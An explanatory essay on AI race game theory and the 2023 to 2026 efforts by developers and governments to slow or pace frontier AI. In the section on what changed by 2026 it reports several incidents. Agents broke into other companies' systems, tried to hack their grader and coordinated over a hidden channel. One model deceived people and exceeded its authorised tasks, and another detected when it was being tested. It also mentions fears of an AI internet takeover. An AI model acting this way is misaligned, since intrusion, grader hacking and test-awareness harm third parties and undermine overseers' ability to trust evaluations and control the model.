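More enmity makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can make disaster less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

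The model does not include calendar time, so a rule that made every team start a year later, with the same skills and the same enmity, would postpone the risk without changing the chance of disaster. A minimum safety level would lower that chance for as long as regulators enforced it. Merging teams, reducing the enmity between them, or steering research towards methods in which skill matters more than haste would change the equilibrium itself. These conclusions depend on the assumption that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do.

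### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Information about rivals is dangerous in this model because teams that learn they are close take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leading team accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. At the same enmity, a team with a lead of 1 or more can choose complete safety.

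Knowing more about a rival's capability can also reduce the risk. If skill matters little (µ = 0.5) and enmity is 0.5, two teams face a 78 percent chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, but 67 percent when each also knows the other's. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, studies the question for rivals that divide their resources between safety and performance. A country that overestimates its rival may put too many resources into performance, so an accurate estimate would make it more careful.

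The race for the atomic bomb may be an example. Polborn (2025) notes in *Competitively irresponsible* that the leaders of the American and German programmes knew in 1942 that a working bomb would probably give its owner a decisive advantage. The German programme never came close to building one, and the Americans would have had less reason to hurry if they had known this.

### More firms, and racing at an expected loss

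*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

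Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and its probability is 40 percent. Even for a firm certain to win, AGI is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. But a firm that drops out while four others continue still expects to lose 80. If it stays as one of five equal competitors, it has a one in five chance of the prize, worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 100, or 12, and expects to lose only 68. (The example assumes that one firm's departure would not change the risk.)

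In the model, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI. Above the critical number of firms, it also makes catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, but below that number it makes catastrophe more likely because firms have fewer resources for safety. A cap on compute can therefore delay AGI and either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the number of firms. Reducing the number of firms changes the incentive to race, and a cautious public project can also help. A firm that can commit to a slower pace may lead its rivals to slow down too.

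Polborn's earlier model weakens the case for mergers. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each competitor beyond the second makes the race less reckless. Whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. If Polborn's model is right, a regulator would achieve more by restraining the most reckless player than by merging the others.

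### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe would ruin both. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", rational players deploy even though they expect a loss.

Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of success, worth 100 to whoever deploys it, and a 70 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses D. A player that deploys first has an expected payoff of 30 − 0.7D. If it waits and its rival deploys, its expected payoff is −0.7D. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so deploying is better by 30 however large D is, and a worse catastrophe would not deter either player. Tan also expects "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, to leave the race unchanged, since the winner would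 still take the prize.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose that waiting brings a 20 percent chance that nobody deploys. A player that waits then expects −0.56D, so waiting is better whenever 0.14D exceeds 30, which means D is above about 214. A large enough catastrophe therefore deters the race if there is even a modest chance of mutual restraint. The assumption about the rival explains most of the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, who find that a large shared loss makes cooperation possible. In their model, developers choose a pace before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and assume that their rivals will accelerate.

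Tan proposes two rules that would change the equilibrium. The first is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the player that deploys and so does not cancel out. It would have to reach 2D, twice each player's loss from the catastrophe, to close the suicide region. No company could pay that much, though Tan thinks the threat of liability could still deter companies from deploying. The second is prize-sharing, in which the winner must give part of its gains to the loser. If the winner in the example kept 60 and gave the loser 40, the advantage of deploying first would shrink from 30 to 6. A delay that changed neither the prize nor the liability would only postpone the same decision.

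### When pacing is an equilibrium

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI developers that can watch each other and change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. As safety research and institutions improve, the level of capability that people know how to control rises at a fixed rate, but the firms can advance faster. There is no danger while the most capable AI stays within that level. Once it exceeds the level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time. A firm "paces" if it advances exactly as fast as the level rises.

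Let full speed be 1 and the speed of safety progress be g. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard above the safety line is constant, the outcome depends on where it falls:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

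When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so if the hazard is smaller than that, both would rather race. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so if the hazard is greater than that, the leader is better off slowing down even without the rival's cooperation. If the hazard is between these two values, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

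With α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths. In the second case, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.15, because the firms give up little growth by keeping to the safe speed. A policy that made safety research faster could therefore change the equilibrium without limiting anyone's speed, although the firms might still race if each expected the other to.

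A temporary speed limit could have a lasting effect if the hazard is intermediate, because firms that were pacing when the limit ended would have no reason to start racing again. If the hazard is low, they would resume racing immediately. Firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the hazard is far too high for everyone else. A late rule would have to overcome a stronger incentive to race, because once capability is far above the safety line, the leader would rather keep racing than wait so long for safety to catch up.

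Secrecy makes it harder to keep firms at a safe pace. If full speed is twice the safe pace, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gains a head start worth three months of full-speed work. For some hazards, firms will keep to the safe pace only if rivals would find out soon enough when one of them speeds up. Placing outside evaluators inside each company could shorten that delay.

This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn how fast their rivals are moving, in time to respond. A public ranking of capabilities might therefore intensify a race, while prompt evidence that a rival has kept to the agreed pace would help to restrain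 it.

### How much each motive contributes

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each motive for racing matters. In the model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. A laboratory that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin all three. Following a scenario from the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half their compute to capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

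Another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard because safety researchers learn more. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of that threshold, each laboratory's counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates accounts for 0.5, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. An industry that set one pace for everyone would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points, since a common delay would not change anyone's odds of winning.

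| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows almost to a halt, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| No reward for speed, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 12% |
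| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The two motives reinforce each other, so the importance of the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the unlimited common rule, while removing it after the laboratories already count all the danger closes only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, which would fall to 44 percent if racing carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to reproduce the assumed 50 percent share, so the model is not independent evidence of that strength. The comparison between one laboratory's restraint and a common rule is more useful than these percentages.

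In this model, regulating safety achieves much less than regulating both safety and speed. If all three laboratories had to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they would move their remaining compute from serving customers to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

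A limit on all laboratories works only while it is in force, because each would still gain by speeding up. Publishing all capability findings immediately would instead change the equilibrium, because no laboratory could get ahead and all would choose to slow down. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private, and what they did publish would help foreign rivals catch up.

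In Gan's model, too, the number of competitors affects the chance of catastrophe, which is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues but not with Polborn's earlier model. Gan assumes that each laboratory brings its own compute, so the increase does not come from splitting a fixed amount of compute among more laboratories.

### Does the winner take everything?

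Tan's results depend on the loser getting almost nothing. Gan models a much milder contest, in which a laboratory one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three are equal. The laboratories still race, so a race does not require a single winner. But in this model, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

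*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the size of the winner's advantage vary, so the loser of a safe race can get anything from nothing to as much as the winner. It concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the value of winning, because a country that built AGI first and kept it under control would still face misuse, a gradual loss of human influence and smaller harms that accumulate. Its rivals might also go to war to stop it.

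So far the evidence counts against a winner-takes-all race. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, and being first has brought companies customers and revenue but has not shut out their rivals. Automated AI research might still make a small lead decisive, and developers who believe it will may race even if they are wrong. A rule that guaranteed rivals a share of the gains could weaken the motive to race, even while it remains unclear whether a small lead would be decisive.

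### Would real developers behave this way?

The models also assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. To test how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

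Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at the higher risk. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly 1.8 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe choice. Players who fell behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

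The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need another test. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Still, the results suggest that people in a race respond more to their rivals than to the danger. If so, a rule that prevents the first unsafe move might achieve more than a warning about the size of the risk. Language models played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and followed more extreme strategies than people did, which could matter if companies or governments use models for advice.

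Even rational developers may doubt that their rivals are rational. In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms suspects that the other might never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

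Better monitoring does not always help the two firms stop. When trust is intermediate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Much faster detection restores the equilibrium in which both stop at once. A rule that made both firms stop on the same day would remove the need to wait. Stopping is permanent in this model, so the rule would have to last only that day. Real developers can restart, so when the rule ended, each would have to decide again whether to trust the other.

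## Attempts by AI developers to slow down together, 2023 to 2026

In the models of AI races, developers who all prefer a slower pace often keep racing because each expects the others to. Real developers have faced this problem in public since 2023, when they ignored a request to stop. By the end of 2026, the heads of several companies had backed a slowdown, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed a model.

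### The pause nobody took

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. More than 1,100 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

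No laboratory stopped training in response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The signers wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, but nobody could check what a rival was training in its own data centre. The pause would also have disadvantaged OpenAI the most, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so competitors could have caught up with GPT-4 while complying. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a competing developer, xAI, within months.

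Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling capable agents from models that were not yet capable agents. That is a reasonable objection to pausing to do laboratory research, but a weaker one to pausing to build institutions, since governments and companies could have worked out how to audit a developer or report an accident without a powerful model to study. They had not finished that work three years later, when the developers' own employees asked for it, though they might not have done it during a six-month pause either.

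### What changed by the summer of 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research that produces stronger AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that this would become "the determining factor of the pace of progress" within a few years. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

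The policy analyst Samuel Hammond explains why faster research makes coordination more urgent. Each new model used to take months to build, which gave others time to test the last one and repair their defences. Full automation would remove that time. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Hammond notes that extending the trend in recent release dates in a straight line would give a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He doubts that daily releases would make sense, so the calculation is better evidence of how much the intervals had shrunk than of what would happen in January.

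The other change was the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Amodei adds that the agents tried to hack the program that graded them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in.

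Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Amodei worries that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more damage, perhaps taking over much of the internet within six to 12 months, though he gives no calculation for that estimate. The problem was not confined to one company. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. AI developers now had a demonstrated failure, though a much less deadly one than they feared, whereas the biologists of 1974 had paused over a hazard that nobody had demonstrated.

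### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later reached 1,224. Notebookcheck lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signers, along with Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

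The 2023 signers were mostly outsiders who wanted an immediate stop. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needed them. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees did not ask anyone to change pace yet.

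Many of the signatories did not have in mind a pace slower than today's. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, pictured a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one. The researcher Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Pacing in this sense makes success harder to recognize. If progress doubles in speed when it would otherwise have quadrupled, pacing has worked, but observers will see only that AI has sped up.

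The government had already shown that it could delay models without any agreement among developers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that the model had abilities similar to those that led to the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each frontier developer would embed outside evaluators, for example from the research group METR, to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap, but the first makes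 the other two more practical, because evaluators could quickly tell a company whether its rivals were keeping to an agreed pace.

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman promised OpenAI would embed evaluators too. Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also supported the plan, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed reassessment. White also reports that Anthropic had recently chosen not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic was therefore inviting some evaluators in while declining testing by a group it had not chosen.

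In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. The fourth part would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The fifth part would pace frontier development more generally.

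A 60-day wait before using a new model slows research without stopping it, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every 90 days, and each one makes research 30 percent faster than the last. If a day's work with the previous model counts as one unit, the laboratory does 90 × 1.3 = 117 units in a cycle without a wait. With the wait, it does 60 × 1 + 30 × 1.3 = 99 units, about 15 percent less. If it finished a model every 20 days, it would always be working three models behind, at 1/1.3³, or about 46 percent, of the pace it could otherwise reach. The wait therefore slows research much more when models arrive quickly, which is when Amodei, who compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, most wants a slowdown.

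Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) In the model, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by about four months, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. The word "significantly" could also weaken the rule, since a company might improve its models in steps too small to count as significant.

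### What developers have done so far

Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun working with Anthropic. The company will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

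The pretraining delay may hurt Anthropic, but it probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland estimates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from versions of the same group's model, so they do not confirm each other. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors did not punish Anthropic's caution that morning, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to conclude that they reward it.

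OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It had reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and this is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up a release for safety.

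OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Customers therefore waited about a month and seem to have received a better-behaved model than the one OpenAI shelved. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes its good scores less reassuring.

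Developers had already promised to stop under certain conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three of them in an August 2026 letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause scaling if its safety procedures did not keep up. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until strong safeguards were in place. Around the time of the letter, OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold. It locked the model down and added precautions, then released GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, which allowed work to resume once there were safeguards, but it also decided for itself whether those safeguards were strong enough.

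### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Later statements list SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the signatory in xAI's place. Mascellino describes four layers of control in the Accord: a company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

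The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so it is closer to the auditing part of Amodei's plan than to pacing.

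In early December, the companies agreed on a set of deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone has audited a model.

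### Why an agreement to slow down might be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on limits to competition, such as fixed prices or reduced output. If car makers agreed to delay better engines, their customers could sue and, if they won, recover three times their losses. An agreement among AI developers to delay better models looks similar, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

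Within days of Amodei's September essay, AI users in Florida and California filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies had publicly agreed to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. It is not clear that the companies agreed to anything, since a company may slow down by itself and may praise a rival's essay. But when executives announce support for a common slowdown within days of one another, plaintiffs can present the announcements as evidence of a deal.

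AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also oppose an exemption, which they call a ruse, and propose ways to structure safety talks without one.

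Whether developers need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to agree on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether one is needed, and some of them could answer that existing law already distinguishes genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. An agreement to share what each company has learned about containing agents would be fairly easy to defend. An agreement not to release stronger models before June would be much harder to defend, because its direct effect is to keep better products from customers.

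Hammond suggests a narrow antitrust exemption under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. He would use it for sharing safety practices, reporting incidents, paying for independent evaluations, and coordinating delays. Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by setting the pace itself. Companies that obey a statutory waiting period have not made an agreement with each other, so a law can impose a delay that the companies may not be free to arrange themselves.

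### Who gains from a slower pace

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In regulatory capture, an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. In May, Sacks and others had opposed a 90-day government review of new models, and the order Trump eventually signed allowed only 30 days, PPC Land reports. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly warns that Amodei's fears are convenient for Anthropic.

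Some parts of the plan would help Anthropic and others would hurt it. A large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and if every developer slowed down by the same proportion, whoever was ahead would stay ahead for longer. But the 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for everyone would delay the leader more than the companies catching up. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would be unlikely to ask for either. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine how each rule affects competition, but it doesn't show that the rules would fail to reduce risk.

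Karpf objects that the industry would be supervising itself. Bank supervisors can do their job, he argues, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic has no such backing, and might earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn. Karpf expects many evaluators to apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001.

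Amodei has partly accepted this objection, since his November plan would legally require evaluators. Karpf would still prefer that the industry not design its own supervision, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already be much more aggressive. His objection applies more strongly to the Accord, under which companies hire their own auditors and face no penalty if the auditors find nothing. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but after Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect those auditors, and no such board exists for AI auditors.

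### Those who want developers to stop

Many critics consider pacing far too weak. Häggström supposes that after six more generations of Anthropic's models, nobody could stop AI. Waiting 14 days at each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days. He thinks that a developer on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do, a position its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that one laboratory stopping would make it easier for others to follow, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

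Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would go without its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This does not fully answer Häggström, who thinks the danger is already high enough to justify stopping. But a single company's halt may achieve much less than Häggström hopes. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than one laboratory's restraint does. Irving's argument works only if rivals follow the company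 that stops. OpenAI did follow Anthropic in promising to embed evaluators, but a company gives up much less by doing that than by halting.

### The fear of losing to China

Opponents of slowing down also worry that China would take the lead. According to White, China's foreign ministry called the September proposal "fearmongering" and gave no sign that the country would slow its own development. But the head of China's state security ministry warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party, so at least some officials take the risks seriously.

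In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including stricter chip controls, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This seems right for the steps developers have taken so far, since a delay of days or weeks fits easily within a lead of four to eight months. But a slowdown of one or two years, which Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk, would exceed that lead. He would then need much tighter export controls or an agreement with Beijing, and Lifland criticises the November essay for saying so little about such an agreement.

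### Weeks of delay and a few new checks

The voluntary measures have delayed some dates by weeks. OpenAI replaced a model planned for October with one in November, and Anthropic moved a training run from November to January. The measures have probably delayed dangerous capabilities by less, because research continued in the meantime. No one has been able to measure any delay from the 2023 letter.

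The measures have made at least one small difference, since OpenAI did not sell a model it judged too deceptive, though it could still have used the model internally. Anthropic also has outsiders who could notice problems before a release. These evaluators have only just started, and whether any of this has made catastrophe less likely depends on what they find and whether the company acts on it.

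None of the measures has ended, so nobody knows whether companies would keep the habits without the promises. Amodei has one reason to think they might. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Pressure from recruits could keep a popular practice going without a law. It is less likely to preserve a long delay, because each month of waiting gives a competitor another month to catch up.

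## How much risk a delay removes

Developers delayed their models by weeks in 2026, and Amodei hopes that rules could provide a delay of a year or two. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out what a delay that long would achieve. The calculation is clearest for a single developer with no rival, because it can stop and restart without falling behind.

### Three versions of a 12-month pause

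Suppose this developer goes through the takeoff period at full speed in 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, like the racing laboratories in Gan's model. Both figures come from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. In the delay scenario, the developer stops for 12 months at the start and then follows its original path exactly.

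If all the danger comes from the steps to stronger models and nobody learns anything, a delay postpones the risk but leaves H at 1.386 and the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent.

If models are also dangerous while they run, the pause increases the risk. Gan gives the model in use at the start a hazard of 0.00235 a month, so the 12-month pause adds 0.028 to H and raises the chance to 75.7 percent. With a more dangerous model, at a hazard of 0.05 a month, the same pause would add 0.6 and raise the chance to 86 percent.

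The pause can reduce risk a great deal if safety researchers keep working. Gan assumes that each month of their usual work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, so after 12 months about 0.36 of it remains (0.917^12). This lowers the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, a little less than before because the new knowledge also makes the current model safer. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Because the knowledge remains after the pause ends, the pause lowers the risk as well as delaying it.

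These inputs are assumed, not measured. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and guessed that strict limits on risk could reduce it to around 40 percent. Gan treated those limits as a 12-month pause and chose the 8.3 percent to make the answer 40 percent. The calculation therefore can't confirm that a year's pause would reduce the risk that much, but it does show how productive safety research would have to be for that to happen. If the research were half as productive, a one-year pause would leave a 57 percent chance of catastrophe, and the pause would have to last two years to reduce it to 41 percent.

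The starting level of risk is just as uncertain. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent. If a developer starts at 10 percent, the same pause would lower the risk to about 4 percent, a reduction of six percentage points instead of 35. That difference matters when weighing a pause against its drawbacks.

### When another month is worth taking

Extending a pause briefly reduces risk if m × A is greater than w, where m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model already running. At the start of Gan's scenario, m × A is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, and w is 0.002. (The 0.086 is the continuous rate that corresponds to 8.3 percent a month.) An early pause would reduce risk even if safety research removed just 0.2 percent of later hazard each month.

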